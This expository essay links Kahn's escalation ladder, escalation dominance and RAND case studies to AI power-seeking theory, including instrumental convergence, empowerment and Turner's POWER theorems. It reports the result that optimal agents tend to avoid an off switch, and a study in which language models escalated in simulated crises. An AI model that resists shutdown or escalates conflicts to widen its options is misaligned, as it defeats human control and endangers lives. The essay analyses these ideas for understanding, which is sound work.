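# Escalation Dominance and Power-Seeking in AI War Planners

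## The escalation ladder and the power-seeking optimizer

Cold War strategists developed the idea of escalation dominance with nuclear conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. A state has it when it can escalate a conflict in ways that hurt its adversary, while the adversary has nothing to gain by escalating in return. In the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking is an agent's tendency to move toward positions from which it could bring about many different outcomes, largely regardless of its goal. Philosophers and computer scientists began studying it because they worried that machines might resist their makers.

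Both ideas treat options as valuable. Together they raise the question of whether an AI war planner that seeks the widest freedom of action would systematically push a conflict to higher levels. The concept of "levels" owes a great deal to Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, which needs explaining before it can be applied to an AI planner.

### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, in 1947 as a physicist working on weapons design. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* made him infamous for arguing that a country could fight and win a nuclear war. At the time, he still wrote that leaders would probably fail to control escalation. The magazine Prospect traces his change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended without a war and suggested that leaders might be able to manage a nuclear confrontation step by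 step, at least in its early stages.

Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) describes an escalation ladder with forty-four rungs, from a quarrel that neither side takes very seriously to a war in which both sides fire everything they have. He sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by thresholds, six by the count of a reviewer in The Harvard Crimson (1965). Crossing a threshold changes the kind of conflict.

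| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | An example | What changes on entering the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | The two sides start using the language of crisis |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force (5) | Someone rocks the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12) | Nuclear war stops being unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, as an example to the enemy (21) | One side openly and deliberately uses nuclear weapons |
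| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26) | The homeland is no longer a sanctuary |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | All-out attack on the enemy's weapons (38) | General war begins, with cities still off limits |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Spasm war (44) | Cities become targets |

Most of the rungs on Kahn's ladder come after the first use of nuclear weapons at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Prospect interviewed, counts almost thirty ways of using the weapons above that point. Kahn named rung 15 "barely nuclear war" and imagined it as an accident, or as a strike that one side disguises as an accident. The Cuban missile crisis reached only rung 9, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted with some alarm in 1965.

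An act's height on the ladder depends on more than the damage it does. In his descriptions of the rungs, reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, Kahn put a "peaceful" worldwide blockade at rung 20, one step above a limited attack on the enemy's forces, because a blockade goes on and on. Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, lists eight factors that Kahn thought governed the degree of escalation. They include damage, the precedents that an act breaks, the resolve or recklessness it shows, and how close to all-out war it seems to bring the two sides. The order of the rungs therefore depends on judgments about how each act will look, and a different strategist could reasonably have ordered some of them differently.

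Kahn knew this and described the ladder as a metaphor, a teaching aid and a "scenario generator", a device for inventing routes from a Cold War dispute to some kind of aftermath, rather than as a forecast. He even drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. He also suggested an alternative image, a department store elevator with seven floors, where each floor offers a range of goods at its own level of intensity and the decision-makers on either side choose among them. The elevator is arguably the better image because it emphasizes the thresholds, but the ladder is the one people kept using.

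Critics have mostly attacked how people use the ladder. Krepon complains that American planners assumed the Soviets would respect the rungs, an assumption that turned out after the Cold War to be badly wrong. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND report for the US Army, that the ladder works as a shared guide only if both sides see the same rungs in the same order and agree on which one they are standing on. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, another RAND study, Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) point out that you cannot fall up a ladder, whereas states can and do escalate without meaning to. They prefer the image of two climbers on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

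### What counts as escalation

Morgan and colleagues also define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Mazarr and colleagues still use this definition. Flying more sorties against the same targets makes a war more violent but may not cross such a threshold, while bombing a supply depot in a country that has so far stayed out of the war almost certainly would.

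Escalation thresholds exist in people's minds and don't always track the damage done. The first firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, killed more people and did more damage than any later air raid, including Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. The two sides can also disagree about whether an act crosses a threshold. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defense target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, because the act was deliberate but was not meant to escalate the conflict.

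Escalation can also go in different directions. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict through new types of weapons or targets. Horizontal escalation widens its geography, as Iraq tried to do in 1991 by firing missiles at Israel, which was not fighting in the Gulf War. Morgan and colleagues add political escalation, such as adopting more extreme war aims or dropping rules that protect civilians. In practice the categories overlap, as in the 1942 American raid on Tokyo, which struck both a new place and a new kind of target.

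Escalation in one direction is hard to compare with escalation in another. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration suggested answering a Soviet-led attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviets or their allies somewhere else, such as Cuba, where American conventional forces were stronger. The idea failed because Moscow might not have minded losing Cuba much if it was winning Europe. Kahn included a move of this sort on his ladder (rung 13, "large compound escalation"), but any single ladder has to rank moves in different directions in one order, and a model that treats the rungs as steps on a line has the same defect.

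### What an optimizer is

An optimizer is an agent that chooses whichever course of action scores best on its objective. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which one agent chooses actions over time and each action leads, with some probability, to a new state of the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version in which the result of every action is certain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

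Take an invented case. A hostile navy has blockaded an island, and a planning program has the job of getting supplies through. Its objective gives one point for every ship that lands. The program can accept an inspection deal, under which one ship lands every week from now on. Or it can attack the blockade, in which case nothing lands for three weeks and then two ships land every week. Write γ (gamma) for the discount rate, so that a point next week is worth γ points today, a point in two weeks is worth γ², and so on. Adding up all the weeks gives:

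- the deal: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- the attack: 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + … = 2γ³/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.5 the deal is worth 2 points and the attack 0.5, so the program takes the deal. With γ at 0.9 the deal is worth 10 and the attack about 14.6, so the program starts a naval war. It switches from the deal to the attack at a γ of roughly 0.79. The goal and the facts are the same in both cases. The only difference is the time horizon, which is longer when γ is closer to 1.

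The arithmetic has no term for anger, ambition or a threshold. Like the NATO planners with their Tomahawks, the program would choose the attack because it is useful. The calculation leaves out sailors' lives and the possibility that the other side might see a new kind of war, because no one wrote them in. The least realistic part of this example is that the blockading navy never responds.

A program meant to protect a pipeline or win an election abroad might take many of the same steps as one meant to land ships. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put the idea forward in two papers of 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated it with a robot whose goal is to play good chess, and which should therefore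 try to stay on, since it can't play when it is off. The abstract he posted as *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) had already applied the reasoning to protecting one's goals from alteration and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its standard wording, which is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and observed that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though people with all sorts of aims have good reason to file one.

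### Holding an option and using it

Morgan and colleagues describe the strategist's ideal as being able to win at any level of escalation and to choose the level at which the two sides settle the matter. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a formal measure of power, one of which Thorstad labels "preserving options tends to be optimal". The strategist wants every option available, and an optimizer seems to do better that way for most goals one might give it. This might suggest that a well-built AI war planner would pursue escalation dominance without anyone asking it to.

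The two literatures developed separately, though, and this conclusion is not an established result. Kahn was writing about superpowers that could destroy each other, while Bostrom's examples include a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach. The subjects did meet briefly at a conference in 2008, when the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he had been discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied, in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), that unfortunately even chess robots could do harm. No published work seems to connect Kahn's ladder directly to the theory of power-seeking. The nearest is probably *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment in which language models made decisions for nations in simulated crises. The paper speculates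 that the models tended to equate military spending and deterrence with power and security, but this describes how some models behaved and does not address the theory. The comparison between the strategist and the optimizer is therefore an argument built from both literatures, and it has the weaknesses of each.

One weak point is the difference between holding an option and using it. A state holds an option if it can fight at a given rung, and uses it by moving the conflict to that rung. A country with nuclear missiles on its submarines always holds options at the top of the ladder, but it is almost always near the bottom. Mazarr and colleagues describe wartime escalation in just these terms. Typically a state does something it could have done before but had avoided because the act looked dangerous, costly, premature, distasteful or unnecessary. Kahn (1970), in *The Concept of Escalation*,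 thought that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by raising its effort, provided the other side did not match the increase. Each side holds back mostly because it fears the other's reaction.

In his criticism of Bostrom, Thorstad makes a similar distinction between the claim that something would be useful for an agent's goals and the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

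Kahn's ladder blurs the line between holding a capability and using it, because some of its rungs are preparations. Mobilizing troops is rung 6, putting strategic forces on "super-ready" status is rung 11, and evacuating cities takes up three rungs. A state that wants the option of fighting at rung 30 may have to climb part of the ladder to acquire it. But Kahn noticed that the United States had kept its nuclear bombers and missiles on partial alert for years, that the alert had built up gradually, and that by 1965 hardly anyone in the country objected. The same readiness can be seen as escalation or as normal, depending on how it came about and who is judging it.

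Mazarr and colleagues think that once one side has broken a limit, it is difficult to restore short of ending the war, even though a nation can in principle always de-escalate. A move up the ladder may therefore open some choices and close others, including the choice of going back.

How much this matters depends on the kind of optimizer. A goal-directed planner, like the program supplying the island, keeps options open only when that serves its particular goal. An option-maximizing planner's only objective is to maximize the range of outcomes it can still bring about. The worry applies most clearly to this second kind, and the question is whether it would only hold the upper rungs or keep moving the conflict onto them.

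## What escalation dominance requires and how often it is achieved

In *On Escalation*, Herman Kahn defined escalation dominance quite modestly, as a capacity that, other things being equal, gives one side "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder" (quoted in Morgan 2012, *Dancing with the Bear*). Kahn thought it depended on how the two sides' forces compared on the rung they occupied, what each side expected to happen if the confrontation moved to other rungs, and what means each side had of moving it there.

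Kahn defined escalation dominance within a region of the escalation ladder, so a state can dominate one region and not another. During the Cold War, for example, Western strategists feared that the Soviets could fight a European war at a level that favored them, leaving NATO to choose between losing and escalating. Kahn held that dominance depends on expectations as well as forces. A state that would win at rung 21 gains little from that advantage at rung 12 if its adversary doubts it would escalate that far.

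Later writers kept only part of this. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* says an adversary can lack a useful reply either because it has no way to escalate or because its options would leave it no better off. It adds the condition that the adversary recognize its position, since threats of escalation should work only to the extent that it does.

The US Air Force's 2003 doctrine on strategic attack, which RAND quotes, defines escalation dominance more strictly than RAND does. It requires the ability to raise the enemy's "costs of defiance" and to deny the enemy any chance of neutralizing those costs or escalating in return. RAND's definition allows the adversary to have moves left, as long as they are bad ones. The Air Force definition also doesn't mention what the enemy believes.

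*Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful*, a 2026 Derasat article by Omar AlUbaydli, the Bahraini think tank's research director, broadens the term in another way. AlUbaydli argues that a state can also have dominance because it tolerates retaliation better than its opponent does. On this view, the United States failed to win in Vietnam because it lacked escalation dominance, despite its far greater military power.

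The predictive value of escalation dominance depends heavily on whether it includes endurance. Analysts can compare forces before a war, at least roughly, but they usually learn how much punishment each side will take only by watching the war. By then, they can use the term to explain the result but not to predict it. RAND concedes something close to this when it warns that the label adds no information beyond what one already needs to apply it.

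### How dominance works in theory

In a hypothetical dispute over a fishing ground, State B's large coast guard crowds out State A's boats, so B is winning at the bottom of the escalation ladder. But A has a much stronger navy and air force. If B can see that it would lose a naval battle, and an air war after that, it has no good response when A threatens to send destroyers. B pulls its boats back without a fight, and the two governments settle on terms that favor A.

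For this outcome, A must be superior on the higher rungs, B must recognize this and decide not to climb, and the two sides must then settle at a rung that suits A. Any of these four conditions can fail.

A may be superior at some levels of conflict but not others. Miles (2018), in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*, argues that such gaps create the pressure to escalate that dominance is meant to remove. Miles, who worked on nuclear deterrence policy under Presidents Obama and Trump, gives the example of Russia. If Moscow expects to lose a conventional war against the United States, it has a reason to use nuclear weapons, where it can compete better and may win. The stronger side can also face this pressure. In the fishing quarrel, A is losing at the coast guard level, and if the threat of destroyers fails, A has a reason to send them.

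B may also fail to see what A can do. Fitzsimmons (2017) points out in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* that superiority does not deter an opponent who doubts it. Even if B recognizes A's superiority, it may escalate anyway. Miles concedes that an opponent who accepts risk might gamble that the dominant side will give up rather than accept the losses needed to win. For example, B might accept losing ten ships if it thinks A will not accept losing two.

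The last condition, a settlement at a rung the stronger side prefers, is the reason to want dominance. RAND reasons that the goal is the best outcome with the fewest losses, and that losses and risks tend to rise with escalation. Having escalation dominance is therefore not in itself a reason to escalate. A wants the fishing ground with as few losses as possible, so its navy is most useful if it can secure the ground without leaving port.

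Whether a goal-directed planner has good reason to use its option to escalate can depend on its forces, even when its goal stays the same. With superiority on every rung, it would normally have good reason to keep a conflict low. With superiority only on the upper rungs, it could have good reason to escalate to where it is strong.

Dominance also cannot be mutual, since both sides can't have the clear ability to prevail. Miles thinks it is therefore stabilizing during a crisis but can be destabilizing over the years when states build their forces. In 2008 RAND found that Chinese and American military doctrine each seemed to assume its own side would suppress the enemy's escalation by dominating the conflict, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

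### RAND's cases

According to Morgan, who led RAND's study for the Air Force, a growing number of Pentagon war games from the late 1990s on ended in uncontrolled escalation, although their scenarios called for only limited American intervention against clearly weaker opponents. Analysts first blamed overaggressive players on the enemy team or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios, but the escalation happened with too many different players and scenarios for either explanation to hold. After one such game in 2004 surprised both its players and its controllers, the Air Force asked RAND to study the risks of escalation.

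The historical cases that RAND examined resemble the games. They suggest that even a vastly stronger side has difficulty achieving dominance over a committed adversary. Attempts to impose it more often brought reciprocal escalation than dominance, as the weaker side looked for ways to blunt the advantage, prolong the conflict and find strengths its enemy lacked.

Operation Allied Force, NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, comes closest to a success. RAND judges that NATO gradually achieved something approaching escalation dominance and that Belgrade eventually recognized it. Serbia had air defenses, which were largely ineffective, and could hope that NATO's bombing errors would divide the alliance or that help would come from abroad. One by one, these failed to weaken NATO's resolve. Even in this case, the outcome depended more on expectations than on forces, because NATO could outgun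 Serbia from the first day and what changed over the campaign was mostly Serbia's estimate of how long NATO would keep going.

States have done much worse in the wars against insurgents and militias that RAND examined. In every historical case, the state had far stronger conventional forces, and most of these states tried to use them to gain dominance. They often won impressive tactical victories but rarely achieved their goals. Conventional force worked mainly when it protected the local population. When states emphasized offensives, escalation ended up helping the insurgents.

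RAND argues that weaker adversaries sometimes achieved escalation dominance over American forces by exploiting the United States' unwillingness to accept many casualties when it had little at stake. Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 are the usual examples. But RAND also finds that overwhelming force seems to deter escalation in peace operations if the intervening state deploys it at the outset and keeps its aims modest. More ambitious aims tended to set off chain reactions.

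During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces attacked communist sanctuaries in Cambodia and Laos, drove their enemies deeper into both countries and, in Morgan's account, helped destabilize the governments there. Meanwhile, the leaders of the weaker communist side deliberately prolonged the war. Delay favored them because reunifying Vietnam mattered more to them than defeating an insurgency mattered to Washington. Morgan, following the strategist Fred Iklé, treats this delay as escalation in time, which Kahn's ladder cannot represent.

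RAND's cases don't give a success rate for escalation dominance, and they probably underrepresent its clearest successes. A weaker state that sees it would lose at every level may give way early or never start the quarrel, leaving no war to study. Still, RAND's irregular wars are a fair test of the common belief that a large enough advantage in firepower will settle a conflict, and in most of them it didn't.

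RAND also found that escalation dominance is easiest to achieve when it is least needed. The United States might well achieve it against a state with weak conventional forces and no nuclear weapons. RAND considers the attempt dangerous against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons, and recommends treating dominance more as an aspiration than as a policy objective.

### Counting crises

Two statistical studies of nuclear advantage, published in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, reached apparently opposite results. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig compiled 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail, even after he controlled for conventional forces and for the way states select themselves into crises. He proposed that the side with more warheads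 would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a somewhat greater risk of one.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an adversary to change its behavior. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without suffering much itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at taking territory, and a state that used them would face severe consequences.

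The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kroenig asked whether it helps to have more nuclear weapons than another nuclear state, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether it helps to have any. Kroenig's winners also include states that only wanted to keep what they had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at attempts to make another state act. Nuclear superiority may help a state hold its ground more than it helps it extract concessions.

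Kroenig's sample is smaller than its 52 pairings suggest, because they come from only twenty crises and each pair of states appears twice, once from each side. Neither study measures escalation dominance. A state can have the larger arsenal without being superior on every rung, and warhead counts don't show whether the adversary recognized the advantage, which is the condition that RAND emphasizes.

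### The argument over pursuing it

In 1980 the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne made the boldest public case for something like escalation dominance in their article *Victory Is Possible*. In a passage Fitzsimmons quotes, they said an adequate American deterrent had to deny the Soviet Union "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict". The United States had promised to defend distant allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and they argued that nobody would believe the promise if keeping it meant national suicide. They therefore wanted to combine an offensive strategy against the Soviet state with defenses at home, which they thought could hold American casualties to about twenty million.

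The political scientist Robert Jervis rejected this way of thinking in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). He argued that as long as the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities after any American attack, an advantage at a lower level of conflict protected nothing. The side losing there could fight on or escalate anyway, and the winning side had as much to fear from further escalation. In his view, the outcome depended on which side was more willing to run risks, and a favorable balance at any one level was weak evidence of that willingness.

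Gray and Payne answered that defenses would make the difference. Miles is more sympathetic to dominance than Jervis was, but his own figures support Jervis here. If a country can tolerate L of an enemy's N warheads getting through, its defenses must stop a fraction 1 − L/N of them. With an invented L of 5, the defenses must stop 90 percent of an attack by fifty warheads and 99 percent of an attack by five hundred. Miles uses the same two percentages to illustrate the difference between facing a minor and a major nuclear power. The major power can also buy many warheads for the price of one effective interceptor, so it can always make the problem harder.

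Kroenig's work suggests another answer to Jervis. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but one might suffer more, and that side's leader may be a little quicker to back down. The twenty crises Kroenig studied can't settle whether leaders draw such distinctions in a crisis.

Fitzsimmons, then at the US Army War College, made five objections in 2017, while the Trump administration was preparing its Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy. Miles answered in 2018, after the review came out. His answer depends on separating escalation dominance, which should convince the enemy that it will lose, from flexible response, NATO's old strategy of having enough options at enough levels that the enemy cannot be confident of winning. Miles reads the review as applying flexible response to Russia and China and reserving dominance for minor nuclear powers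 such as North Korea, although the review never uses the term "escalation dominance". By this test, the line Fitzsimmons quotes from Gray and Payne falls somewhere between the two, because an enemy without hope of success has not necessarily lost.

Fitzsimmons's first objection is that the stakes may be unequal. China may care far more about Taiwan than the United States does, and having stronger forces does not make a country more resolute. Miles has no full reply and accepts that even dominance cannot assure victory. Gray and Payne would have said that Americans would be more resolute if they expected to survive. That is plausible, but it brings back the problem of defenses. The objection about unequal stakes seems to me the most damaging of the five, and the RAND cases support it.

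Two further objections are that the American conventional advantage over China and Russia has shrunk, so neither side can be sure who would win a quick regional war, and that new weapons have made the steps on the escalation ladder harder to rank. Fitzsimmons asks where a disabling but reversible attack on American military satellites belongs, and whether a cyberattack on the US power grid is more or less escalatory than missile strikes on European bases. Miles replies that both problems shrink if the United States seeks dominance only over states with much weaker forces. This is a fair answer, but it leaves both objections unanswered for China and Russia, the rivals that matter most.

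Fitzsimmons also argues that leaders under stress misjudge their rivals, and that the pursuit of dominance makes this worse. The side that believes it is dominant may underestimate its adversary's resolve, while the weaker side may rush to use a brief chance to escalate successfully. He admits that poor information is a problem for every strategy. One could add that a very large advantage is easier to judge than a small one, so errors should matter less against a weak opponent than against a near equal.

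The remaining objection is that announcing a policy of dominance is escalatory, because it feeds fears of American aggression and may start arms races. Miles agrees about the arms races, and advises against seeking dominance without the money and the will to win one. He also acknowledges that his solution may not last. If North Korea keeps building missiles, the United States will eventually need so many interceptors to stay ahead that China will think Washington is trying to dominate it too. The United States would then have to give up dominance over North Korea or expect China to build more weapons.

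Fitzsimmons recommends a wide range of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities, better planning and better defenses to keep limited wars limited. He rightly calls the distinction between escalation advantages and dominance a fine one, since a rival looking at the same missiles would have trouble telling which policy they served.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died on the first day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him (Bucy, 2026, *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*). "Escalation dominance" became a favorite buzzword among analysts of the war, according to Derasat. AlUbaydli complained in May that the term had alienated lay readers and puzzled people trained in game theory. He defends it as a rough guide to which side has the upper hand and is better able to escalate or de-escalate as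 it likes.

The war is a good test of the idea because Iran should have been an easy case. Miles had named Iran and North Korea as the kind of state against which dominance was viable, and RAND had thought the United States might well achieve dominance over a state with limited conventional forces and no nuclear weapons. RAND had also warned in 2008 that Iranian leaders might expect Washington to attempt regime change, which would raise the risk of escalation.

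*The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* (Froman, 2026) compares the war's aims with its results after 230 days. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had listed four objectives: to destroy Iran's air force, navy, and missile and drone factories, and to severely reduce its ability to launch missiles. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war for policy, said the goal was to degrade and destroy Iran's ability to project military power. Fitzsimmons quotes Colby as having once observed that American planners after the Cold War had grown "accustomed to escalation dominance".

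By Froman's account, the campaign achieved much of this, sinking Iran's navy and leaving its missile forces much weaker. Twenty-one American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians have died. The United States has also used up interceptors that it needs elsewhere, especially in the Indo-Pacific.

But Iran found that a relatively small number of missiles, drones and mines gave it leverage over the Strait of Hormuz, and therefore over the world economy. Energy prices rose, and Froman says this led to a deal in October in which President Trump allowed the sale of millions of barrels of Russian diesel, which angered Ukraine and the Europeans. Iranian strikes damaged American bases in the region, which host countries had wanted for their own protection. The United States withdrew some forces even as it sent a third carrier group, and it removed its B-1 bombers from a British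 air base amid fears of a terrorist attack.

The United States could achieve all four of Rubio's objectives without Iran agreeing to anything, but reopening the strait on the old terms requires either Iran's cooperation or a costly effort to do without it. In mid-October Froman still listed tolls and periodic attacks on shipping as a possible new normal. Superiority let the United States destroy its targets, but after nearly eight months it had not made Iran comply. One would expect this from Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument about threats, even though the American weapons in this case were conventional.

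Shuker and Milburn (2026) went further in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, judging in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. That was probably premature, since no peace had been settled. At the end of October, Azizi (2026) wrote in *How the War in Iran Could Escalate* that Tehran was unlikely to let Washington end the conflict quickly and might even strike first because it feared an American attack. Jacob Stoil of the US Army War College was calmer in an interview with Raufoglu, *Biggest Clue In US-Iran Conflict Is 'The Dog That Hasn't Barked'*. Renewed strikes had raised fears of a wider war, but Stoil argued that what had not happened might be the more important story.

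People made these judgments in the middle of a war, and Iran has an unusual asset in the strait. The killing of its leader on the first day may also have convinced the government that it was fighting for survival, making it more willing than most states to accept losses. The United States did not have escalation dominance by RAND's definition or the Air Force's, because Iran could hurt it in return. Kahn's more modest definition fits better, because the United States had marked advantages in the region of the escalation ladder where it chose to fight, though Iran responded elsewhere on the ladder.

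## How freedom of action is measured and what the theorems prove

Escalation dominance is one kind of freedom of action, the freedom to choose the level at which a conflict ends. Some strategists consider freedom of action the main object of strategy. In *Introduction to Strategy* (1963), the French general André Beaufre described strategy as a clash between two wills that use force to settle their dispute. He thought the clash came down to a struggle for freedom of action, with each side trying to keep its own and take away the other's. Much of this struggle happens far from the battlefield, since fear of nuclear war or the opinion of neutral countries can stop an army from fighting a battle it would easily win.

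John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, made a similar claim about people in general. In his essay *Destruction and Creation* (1976), he reasoned that people want to survive on their own terms, so one of their basic aims is to improve their capacity for independent action. He added that people who can't manage this alone will accept limits on their independence and form nations, companies and unions, giving up some options to gain others.

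Neither Beaufre nor Boyd explained how to tell which of two positions offers more freedom. A planning program would need a number.

### Counting futures

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of freedom of action called empowerment. It measures how much information an agent's actions can send to its own sensors a fixed number of steps later. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about in that many steps. An agent that can reach eight situations has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ is 8, and an agent that can reach only one has an empowerment of zero.

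In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer drew on a related idea from physics to describe a force that pushes a system toward whichever state leaves the widest variety of future paths open over a set period. In their simulations, a particle in a box drifted to the middle. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, without being given that goal, because the pole can reach other positions more easily from the top.

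An agent that runs on either principle is an option-maximizing planner, so no theorem is needed to show that it will keep its options open. But both measures count a future whether or not anyone would want it, and both look only a fixed distance ahead. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent in the same position can have one level of empowerment if it looks an even number of steps ahead and another if it looks an odd number, so its empowerment has no single long-run value.

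A goal-directed planner is harder to predict because it pursues options only if they help it reach its goal. Turner and colleagues therefore value a position by how useful it would be to agents with many different goals.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word. For a state s and a discount rate γ, it is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

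The symbols mean the following:

- R is a reward function, a list that gives every state a number. Each R stands for one possible goal.
- V*(s, γ) is the most that an agent with goal R can collect from s onward, counting later rewards at the discount rate γ.
- R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The formula subtracts it because the agent has no control over where it starts.
- E is the average over many goals. Someone has to choose which goals to include and how much weight each one gets, and the value of POWER depends on that choice.
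- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average. The remaining rewards carry the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the inverse gives a weighted average reward per step.

POWER is therefore the average reward per step that a perfect player could expect from a position before learning its goal. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ is very close to 1. Nearly all of the agent's score then comes from the state where it ends up. If it can reach k states in which it can stay forever, it will choose the one with the highest reward, so its POWER is the expected maximum of k random rewards.

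One random number falls below x with probability x, and all k of them do with probability xᵏ. The expected maximum is the area under 1 − xᵏ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

| Lasting outcomes within reach (k) | POWER | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

An agent with a single lasting outcome still scores 0.5, because it gets an average reward without choosing anything. A second outcome raises the score a lot, but each further one adds less, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. A planner that maximized POWER would therefore favor escaping a position with few options much more strongly than adding to many options, at least when goals are as random as this.

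### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a small map, which can be pictured as a hallway where a robot chooses among three exits. The right room has two spots, and the robot can stay at either one or move between them. The left room also has two spots, but the robot can stay at only one of them and has to step back from the other immediately. The third exit switches the robot off. Once the robot takes an exit, it can't return to the hallway. With random rewards and γ close to 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the left room 7/12 and the right room 2/3.

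Under Proposition 5.5, if an agent can move from one state to another and back in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a γ of 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, so the robot's position within the right room barely affects its POWER. For an agent with a long horizon, only moves that are hard to undo can change POWER much.

We can compare the rooms using Proposition 6.6. If we rename the spots, the robot can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and something more. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the right room's possible futures contain a copy of the left room's. When one state's futures contain a copy of another's in this way, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most ways of assigning goals.

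Proposition 6.9 extends this from states to actions. Going right tends to lead to more POWER than going left, and also tends to be the optimal choice, at any discount rate. The POWER result assumes the robot cannot return to the hallway after choosing the smaller room. The result about optimal choice assumes the robot has no other way into either room.

Few real environments contain exact copies of this kind, so Theorem 6.13 requires less. It applies to agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run, and it compares only the places and repeating loops where an agent can end up. If one collection of these contains a copy of another, agents tend to end up in the larger collection. It follows, by Corollary 6.14, that an agent with several places to settle will tend not to settle in any particular one.

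This is harmless when the place is a spot on the floor, since the robot can cross it on the way to somewhere else. But the robot can't cross the off state on the way to anything, so it will tend to avoid the off switch altogether. Similarly, Pac-Man would run from the nearest ghost under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's scoring.

### What "most" means

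The word "most" in these theorems refers to a count of the ways a goal's values can be assigned to the possible outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that can end with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. A goal might value death by ghost at 10, the apple at 5 and the cherry at 0. Those three numbers can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. Death is the best ending in two of them, and surviving to eat a fruit is best in the other four. The theorems prove that, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many assignments favor survival as favor death.

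The theorems weight every rearranged goal equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, and designers at least try to write good reward functions.

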